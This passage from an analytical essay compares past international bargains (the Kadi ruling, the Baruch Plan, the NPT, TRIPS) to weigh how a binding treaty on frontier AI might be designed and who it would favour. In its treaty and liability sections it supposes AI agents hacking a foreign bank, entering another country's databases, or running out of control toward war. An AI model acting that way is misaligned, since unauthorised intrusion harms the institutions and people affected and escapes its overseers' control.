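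The judges then ruled in Kadi's favour on the facts of his case. They accepted that the EU did not have to warn him before the first freeze, because he could have moved his money. But the EU had to give him the grounds as soon as possible afterwards, and it never did. He therefore couldn't defend himself, and the judges had nothing to review. They said such a freeze could be justified in principle, but not for someone who had no chance to answer. They annulled the measure for Kadi and Al Barakaat but kept it in effect for up to three months, so that the EU could correct its procedure before the money could be moved.

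The EU soon listed Kadi again after sending him a short summary of reasons. He sued again and won in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2013. The Security Council had created an ombudsperson in December 2009 to examine requests for removal from its sanctions list, and the Sanctions Committee removed Kadi in October 2012.

Britain had argued in the case that Charter duties outranked even the EU's constitutional principles. The judges understandably rejected this argument. An ordinary EU law can't abolish the right to a hearing, but under Britain's argument a committee of diplomats meeting in private could have done so for anyone it listed. A court that takes its authority from a constitution has a strong reason not to let an outside body suspend that constitution's basic guarantees. The ruling left the EU's member governments with conflicting obligations. If they had released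 the money, they would have obeyed European law but breached their duties under the Charter.

### Leaving the last word open

To a constitutionalist, Kadi exposed a fault, because two legal orders gave opposite answers and no rule decided between them. Krisch uses the term pluralism for an arrangement in which several legal orders overlap without a common rule about which prevails, and he thinks it can be more legitimate than a constitution. Halberstam (2012), in *LJIL Symposium Vol 25-2*, sums up the position as the view that politics, not law, governs relations among these legal orders.

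Krisch argues, in part, that no level of government deserves the final say. National governments neglect the foreigners whom their decisions affect, while global bodies are too far from voters for real democratic control. Each level should therefore be able to challenge the others. This argument fits frontier AI fairly well, since Kenyans have no vote on American AI policy and would have very little influence over an agency in Geneva.

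Krisch also worries that if governments wrote a constitution now, the strongest could lock in their present advantages. Rules can also outlast the conditions that made them reasonable. Each American state has two senators, regardless of population. Krisch says population differences were small enough in the late eighteenth century to make this tolerable. They have since grown enormously, but the rule is almost impossible to change. An AI constitution could become outdated much faster. Krisch admits that flexibility has a drawback, since loose rules help only if the participants act in reasonably good faith and events move in a good direction.

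Krisch finally bases his argument on people's loyalties. He holds that citizens should be able to decide which political community they belong to, and that many feel attached to more than one. He cites a 2007 poll in sixteen countries, in which between 26 and 78 percent of respondents wanted their country to make more decisions within the UN, even if this sometimes meant accepting a policy that wasn't its first choice. He warns against reading too much into such figures. The poll is also nearly twenty years old and was not about AI, so it is weak evidence of how much authority people would give an AI agency.

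Constitutionalists reply that people need to know which rule will apply to them, and that the law should treat similar people alike. In November 2007 Switzerland's highest court refused to lift sanctions on Youssef Nada, another businessman on the UN's list, because it thought it could check the Security Council's decision only against *jus cogens*. Less than a year later Kadi won in Luxembourg, so two men on the same list received different protection depending on which court heard them. A developer could face the same uncertainty if one country made it stop training while a court in another let the work continue.

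The political theorist David Held, whom Krisch quotes, adds that if no public principle settles such conflicts, powerful states and markets will. The Kadi case gives this some support. The EU could defy the Security Council's procedure because it is a huge market with a respected court. If a court in Barbados had done the same, foreign banks might have stopped dealing with the country. Krisch concedes that pluralism doesn't automatically help the weak and that much depends on how unequal the parties are.

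In a review essay on Krisch's book, Shaffer argues that some hierarchy is sometimes preferable, depending on the context. That seems right for AI. If Kenya and the United States draw different conclusions from the same test of a model, both can accept the result. But if one court lifted a limit on training for one developer, it could undo the limit for everyone. A final authority is therefore most useful for limits on training, although governments would also find it hardest to accept one there.

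### The checklist applied to AI

The framework that António Guterres requested at Bridgetown would have hardly any constitutional features. According to Head Topics, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill explained that its purpose is to give countries a structure for building their own AI safety infrastructure. It might create an oversight body, but it would not take powers from governments or outrank any law.

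Guterres said in Barbados that power is moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons", according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Constitutions exist to restrain those who hold power, but the non-binding framework he proposes could restrain companies only by encouraging governments to pass laws.

A strict treaty would come much closer to working as a constitution. Some published drafts would ban training above a compute limit and create an agency that can refuse a training run or order a pause. The table compares such a treaty with the other three instruments.

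| Feature | UN Charter | Law of the sea convention | Bridgetown framework | Strict AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates institutions | Yes | Yes | Perhaps an oversight body | Yes, an agency |
| Divides powers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, between the agency and national regulators |
| Ranks above other rules | Above all other treaties | Above older sea treaties, among its members | No | At most above other treaties among its members, and below the Charter |
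| Limits its institutions | Only in general terms | Yes, for the seabed authority | Little to limit | Only if negotiators add limits |
| Provides for review | No general power of review | Yes, for most disputes | No | Only if it has a tribunal |
| Hard to amend | Yes | Yes | No | Yes for the main text, but less so for thresholds |

Judicial review would matter as soon as the agency ordered a company to stop. Suppose a member government secretly tells the agency that a European company is splitting a banned training run across several sites. The agency orders a halt, the EU enforces it through a regulation, and the company sues. Under the reasoning in Kadi, the Court of Justice would review the EU regulation rather than the agency's order, and would ask whether the company had been told the grounds and given a chance to answer them. The agency's order would also carry less legal weight than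 the Sanctions Committee's list did, because Article 103 would not support it. Article 103 would support a halt ordered by the Security Council, but the United States or China could veto that order.

The Kadi judgment also suggests how to design the agency. The agency need not warn a company before a first halt, since the company might copy its model elsewhere, but it should give reasons soon afterwards. The judges noted that courts can use procedures that protect secret sources and still treat the person fairly. A tribunal could hear developers' complaints, much as the seabed chamber hears mining companies. These measures would give the EU's judges much less reason to annul a halt, but would not guarantee that they deferred to the agency, because they insisted on full review in principle.

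The compute limit needs frequent revision, so it would not suit a permanent text. Negotiators could make the company's right to a hearing and the limits on the agency hard to amend, and put the numbers in an annex that is easier to change.

Whether a framework treaty needs to be constitutional as well as binding depends on what it does. If it only has to ensure that Australia learns when an American company's agent has entered its databases, a binding duty to notify it is enough. If the treaty lets an agency stop a company's training run, the company needs limits on the agency's power and someone to enforce them. Negotiators can write those limits and their enforcement into an ordinary treaty, though, so calling it a constitution would add nothing legally.

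Calling a framework treaty a constitution could also lose it votes. *Constitutional Conceits* (Dunoff 2006) examines the claim that the World Trade Organization has a constitution and finds no support for it in the organisation's texts or practice. Dunoff argues that constitutional language, which scholars had hoped would calm the politics of trade, provokes the disputes it was meant to avoid. American senators who might accept a treaty on testing would probably scrutinise it more closely if it were presented as a constitution. Koh called the law of the sea convention a constitution in December 1982, after states had already adopted the text.

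## Shared aims or the interests of dominant powers

A treaty can formally bind all its members equally and still benefit some much more than others. Scholars disagree about why powerful states make binding agreements, and their answers lead to different expectations of a treaty on frontier AI. Some think powerful states limit themselves to win lasting support, while others think they write the terms and weaker states sign because staying out would be worse.

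### Restraint in exchange for consent

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry set out the more hopeful view in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that followed major wars. The winner of a major war can impose nearly anything for a while, but its lead will shrink, and ruling by force takes a lot of resources. Weaker states fear that the winner will either dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry argues that both sides can gain if the winner accepts limits on its power and gives the others a say in common institutions, and they accept its leadership in return. The rules can then keep favouring the winner after its lead has gone.

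His main example is the order the United States built after 1945. The United States tied itself to its allies through NATO and economic institutions where they had votes, although it kept the largest share of those votes. Western European governments wanted American troops to stay, so it would be odd to say that Washington simply imposed the arrangement.

The United States has a selfish reason to sign an AI treaty, because American companies lead now but may not in ten years. If Washington accepted outside tests and a duty to report incidents while it could still shape them, a country that later overtook it would have the same obligations to it. But this reason applies only if American leaders expect their lead to shrink. Leaders who believe that the winner of an AI race will stay ahead permanently would see no need to protect against falling behind later.

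### When staying out is worse

Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) explains how a state can freely join an agreement and still end up worse off. Some states have what Gruber calls "go-it-alone power", the ability to proceed without others and so end the status quo those others preferred. A free trade agreement between Canada and the United States took effect in 1989. Mexico asked for its own the next year, partly because investors might otherwise have favoured Canada. In Gruber's account, Mexico would have preferred that its neighbours had never made their agreement.

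Suppose a small country gets a benefit of 10 from AI under today's rules. The main AI powers then agree to sell their best models only to members of a new treaty. If the country stays out, its benefit falls to 4. If it joins and accepts the treaty's obligations, it gets 7. It will join, even though it ends up 3 worse off than before. Under the kind of bargain Ikenberry describes, joining might instead raise its benefit to 12. The country would sign in both cases, so a long list of ratifications can't show whether a treaty leaves its members better or worse off than before.

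Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), argue that powerful states often gain from keeping international law fragmented. They make many narrow agreements, which stops weaker states from trading a concession on one subject for a gain on another. They prefer occasional negotiations to permanent bodies, give courts and officials little independence, and move to a new forum when the old one becomes more responsive to weaker members.

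Some events of 2026 fit this description. Governments discussed chips in Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip supplies, incidents in talks between Washington and Beijing, and money for poorer countries at the UN. Barbados could therefore hardly trade its support on one issue for help with another. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that Pax Silica's signatories have strong defence, economic and trade ties with the United States. But Finland, Norway and France, none of which dominates AI, launched appeals of their own.

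In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), Antony Anghie shows that nineteenth-century European jurists reserved full sovereignty for states they considered "civilised" by European standards. Colonised peoples had to obey international law without helping to make it. He argues that this hierarchy outlasted the empires. The League of Nations, for example, let European powers govern peoples it considered "not yet able to stand by themselves", and the new states later inherited rules on property and investment that others had written.

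Anghie's argument is hard to test as a general claim, because almost any international rule has some colonial ancestry. But it can be applied to an AI treaty by asking who has to prove their competence to whom. If Kenya's regulator needed a certificate before Kenyan companies could sell AI products abroad, while nobody examined the American regulator, the colonial pattern would have returned. The scheme could protect Kenyans from careless American supervision if both regulators needed a certificate.

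### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to a UN commission that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to processing plants. The authority would also search everywhere for secret work. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Violators would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

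The United States was offering to give up its atomic monopoly, an apparent act of great restraint, but the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons until the last stage. The Soviet veto was also the country's main protection in a UN where the United States could usually win a majority. Within days, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months.

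The commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Historians still disagree about whether any version could have succeeded, given that Stalin already had a bomb programme. The failure supports the half of Gruber's theory that says go-it-alone power works only on states that exclusion would hurt, because the Soviet Union could build the weapon itself. China is in much the same position on AI because it has its own developers. An AI treaty that made China open its data centres before American companies stopped training would face Gromyko's objection again, so the two countries would probably have to take each step together.

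### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is openly unequal. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Any of the five can block an amendment to the treaty. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. In return they get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI that every member will pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith.

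The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their joint text of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons pressed for a binding article on disarmament, and the next draft contained one, so weaker states did influence the terms.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good record of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. American security guarantees and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged states from building weapons. The treaty did not stop India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, or North Korea, which was a member.

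Its record on disarmament is much weaker. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended. All five recognised states still have nuclear weapons, and China is building more. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

The members without nuclear weapons once had a way to press the others, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally due to run for 25 years. In 1995 they agreed to make it permanent, partly in exchange for promises that included a ban on nuclear tests, which is still not in force.

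A country such as Mexico is safer if its other neighbours have no nuclear weapons, even while the United States keeps thousands, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) serves a shared aim on unequal terms. The treaty gave members without nuclear weapons precise duties, which inspectors checked, while Article VI, on disarmament, set no deadline or numerical target. An AI treaty could repeat this mistake by pairing exact limits on new developers with a vague promise to share AI's benefits.

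### Patents on medicines

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) took effect in 1995. It requires members to protect patents for at least 20 years, including patents on medicines, which dozens of countries had not previously granted. Most poor countries would mainly be paying for inventions from other countries.

Developing countries accepted TRIPS, the agreement on intellectual property, because they could get the World Trade Organization's trade benefits only by accepting its whole package of agreements. The United States and the European Community also withdrew from the older trade agreement, so a country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. This is a very clear example of go-it-alone power, though some of these countries may still have gained overall from better access for their exports.

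In 1998 a group of drug companies sued South Africa over a law intended to make medicines cheaper, when HIV treatment could cost more than $10,000 a year. In early 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of HIV drugs for $350. The companies dropped their case that April after protests around the world. In November the trade organisation's members declared in Doha that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health.

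Poorer countries had won an important point, but it took years to put into use. Countries without drug factories could not import cheap copies made under another country's compulsory licence until members agreed on a further rule in 2003. The first shipment, from Canada to Rwanda, left five years later. Meanwhile, the United States sought stricter patent rules in separate trade deals, much as Benvenisti and Downs would expect.

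### Who has the models, the money and the responders

The present distribution of AI gives a few countries the kind of power Gruber describes. The United States and China have the frontier developers and also the headquarters of most leading listed AI companies, according to the World Bank.

Computing power is at least as concentrated, partly because a few companies have so much money to spend. The World Bank projects that five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) will have more than $750 billion in capital spending in 2026, which is more than Argentina's economy produced in 2025.

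Other countries have some bargaining power. The Democratic Republic of Congo mined 52 percent of the world's tantalum, which chipmakers use, in 2025. Older capabilities have also become cheap. Processing a million tokens, or pieces of text, with a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT cost about $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. People can also download and adapt open models. But the share of notable new models released openly has been falling since 2020, and cheap access to an old model doesn't help much against an attacker who has a new one.

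Before the Bridgetown summit in November, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six, as Mediafax and Head Topics reported. Head Topics says he took the figures from the World Bank, which says that high-income countries host more than 500 computer security teams, while six low-income countries have a team that belongs to FIRST, the main international forum for such teams. The gap is certainly large, but these figures don't measure it, because they compare teams with countries and leave out teams in low-income countries that haven't joined FIRST. The teams also handle cyberattacks in general rather than AI incidents.

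According to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. He can't have meant this literally, because all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The UN's earlier count of 118 countries outside the prominent initiatives is more careful and supports much the same conclusion.

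Interest in AI is widespread. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the UN General Assembly in September, up from about 50 the year before. He added that AI can do harm wherever people use it without safeguards, not only at the frontier. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, a 2026 opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, lists dangers that may affect African countries disproportionately, including fraud, lost jobs and automated decisions based on foreign data. A treaty on frontier models alone would leave out many of these. Choosing what a treaty covers is a form of power, and poorer countries might reasonably ask what they would gain from helping to police laboratories in other countries.

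### What smaller states are asking for

Mia Mottley of Barbados complained in Bridgetown that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She wants her government to have an emergency off switch and said, "It has to be a condition of the sale."

This switch and her demand that a developer pay when its agent hacks a Barbadian bank cover different dangers. The off switch would work on models that Barbados has bought. Disconnecting the user is the simplest method for a model that runs in a foreign data centre, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains, whereas software on a local machine is harder to shut down from outside. But the agent that hacks the bank may belong to a company that has sold Barbados nothing. The off switch would not stop that agent, so Barbados would need the liability rule.

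Countries also have to worry that another government will cut off their access to AI models. In June 2026, the United States used export control rules to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's advanced models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off access for everyone, and British customers lost service without warning. A treaty that gave Barbados a right to disconnect but no assurance of supply would leave it exposed to this risk.

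The proposed capacity-building fund, which still has no named donors, is meant to help with skills, data and affordable computing power. Its $3 billion target is less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue, as Guterres noted in *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. In July he said he would urge the General Assembly to establish the fund, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance*.

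The five American companies will spend $3 billion in about a day and a half. Divided equally among the 111 countries that Guterres mentioned, that sum would come to $27 million each. That wouldn't train a frontier model, but it could pay for a small testing team for several years. Such a team could check models in local languages. The UN's scientific panel has pointed out that models can be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles.

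Governments have so far promised access in much weaker terms than they use for trade. The declaration from the Delhi summit, which 88 countries and international organisations endorsed, relies on a charter that it calls "voluntary and non-binding", according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems*. The summit also attracted investment commitments of more than $250 billion for AI infrastructure. Investors will direct most of that money according to expected profits rather than which countries have the fewest incident teams.

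### Companies as a third source of power

A treaty may reflect what a few companies want rather than a bargain between strong and weak states. Susan Sell's *Private Power, Public Law* (2003), for example, traces the TRIPS agreement largely to the chief executives of twelve American corporations, who organised in 1986, drafted proposals with their counterparts in Europe and Japan, and persuaded governments to adopt them.

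AI companies already have unusual access to governments. When the UN Security Council met in September to discuss AI's dangers, the chief executives of leading developers briefed it. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* notes that, apart from member states' representatives, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry. Nobody spoke for civil society, and the Council left out AI's effects on work and inequality. Its mandate of peace and security partly explains this, but the companies still helped define the problem that governments were discussing.

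Some politicians suspect that leading developers want rules that would entrench their dominance, according to the Mail & Guardian article. A company's support for a rule doesn't make it a bad rule. Requiring outside testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would mainly affect the leading companies. A licence that required ten years of safety records would be more suspicious, since it would keep out newcomers while placing almost no burden on established companies.

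The German group AlgorithmWatch thinks governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, objected to the Finnish-Norwegian appeal because a treaty would take years to negotiate, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing law now, including laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

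Spielkamp is right that governments needn't wait for a treaty, and the order to Anthropic shows how quickly a government can act against a company on its own territory. But his answer is less useful to smaller countries, because a country like Barbados could never stop Anthropic the way the US government could. If American officials chose not to prosecute a company for an attack on a Barbadian bank, Barbados would have very little recourse under existing law.

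### Five tests of a draft

The three older cases suggest what to ask about any proposed text.

- **Who wrote it?** Article VI of the NPT exists because countries without the bomb could change the superpowers' draft.
- **Do its duties fall on the strong?** They should be as exact as the duties of everyone else.
- **Who votes on changes?** A formal veto matters, and so does the number of votes a group needs to block something.
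- **Who may leave cheaply?** A state that loses little by leaving can threaten to go and get its way.
- **Who gains access?** This includes access to models, money and test results, and the rules should say when it begins.

The table applies them to three texts that differ greatly in legal force. The draft treaty is the annotated one from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it includes a halt on larger models.

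| Test | Call for Control | US-China dialogue | Annotated draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Finland and Norway led; 20 states and the European Commission signed first | The two governments | Private authors |
| Duties on the strong | Requests to companies, mostly in countries that haven't signed | Only the two take part, with few known duties | A halt on large new models, and monitoring of chips everywhere |
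| Who votes | Nobody yet | Each must agree | A council of 15, with five permanent members and no veto |
| Who may leave cheaply | Everyone | Both | Countries with few chips |
| Who gains access | A promise of expertise and trusted evaluation for every region | The two governments | Owners keep existing models; new large ones need an exception |

The Call for Control does well partly because it requires so little. Its first signatories also came from a narrower range of countries than its global language suggests. The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland included only Kenya and South Africa from Africa, and nobody from Latin America or the Caribbean. None of the first signatories hosts a frontier developer, so they were weaker AI powers writing rules that the stronger ones can ignore.

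Middle powers could gain go-it-alone power of their own if they acted together. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr's argument that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should open their combined markets only to developers that accept testing and audits. This would affect American companies, but also small states that had no part in writing the terms. If developers designed their tests for Europe and India, Barbados might have to accept a test that nobody had run in its creole.

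The US-China dialogue fails most of the tests from the standpoint of other countries. On 20 September, the day before the Call appeared, senior officials from the two countries pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. No other country has a vote or a right to the information they exchange. Yet a country such as Kenya would benefit if the talks stopped a runaway agent from starting a war between the two. An agreement that excludes other countries can serve a shared aim when its duties fall on the states that create the danger.

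The annotated draft is the hardest case to judge because it sets the same limit for everyone. It would burden the strongest states, since the United States and China would have to stop training larger models, whereas the NPT never stopped the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from building more bombs. But the draft lets companies keep the models they already have, so a country without one would stay behind for as long as the halt lasted. An exception needs two-thirds of the council, so if all 15 members voted, six could block it, for example the five permanent members of the Security Council and one other.

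The draft's rules on leaving would also affect states unequally. The requirement to give up large chip clusters on departure would hurt states with many chips the most. But the draft allows attacks on a former member that tries to build superintelligence, and this clause would restrain weak states more than strong ones. Few countries could carry out such attacks, and they would be far more willing to bomb a data centre in a small country than one in China or the United States, which have nuclear weapons.

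### Where shared aims end

Shared aims and unequal terms coexist most easily in testing. Neither the United States nor Kenya wants a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Even if Kenya saw only a summary of an American test, the test could still make Kenyans safer. Similarly, under a duty to report intrusions, the United States would send more warnings than it received, but other countries would have to warn it if their agents entered American systems.

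Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, cited cross-border risks as his reason for signing the Call. That reason applies even to a small state with less influence than the great powers. Such a state can sensibly accept a smaller role in return for protection, provided it can see whether the protection works.

It is less certain that a halt to frontier AI development would serve shared aims. If AI threatens human survival, everyone benefits from stopping, including people in countries that never had a frontier model. If the danger is much smaller, a halt mainly preserves the leaders' advantage, and countries that wanted to catch up give up that chance for little benefit. Governments that estimate the danger differently will therefore disagree about whether the same treaty is fair.

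The interests of poorer countries and dominant powers conflict directly on liability and access. A developer loses whatever a Barbadian bank recovers from it, and a guarantee of supply would stop the United States from withholding access as a policy tool, as it has already done. Appeals to a common danger will not settle these conflicts, so poorer countries will have to bargain. Benvenisti and Downs's account suggests that they should discuss safety and money in the same forum.

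The Montreal Protocol on ozone, as amended in 1990, states that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on financial help and technology transfer. An AI treaty could go further and delay some of poorer members' duties until the capacity fund had received a stated amount. Countries that host frontier developers could take on their duties at once, since they don't need the fund to test their own companies' models.
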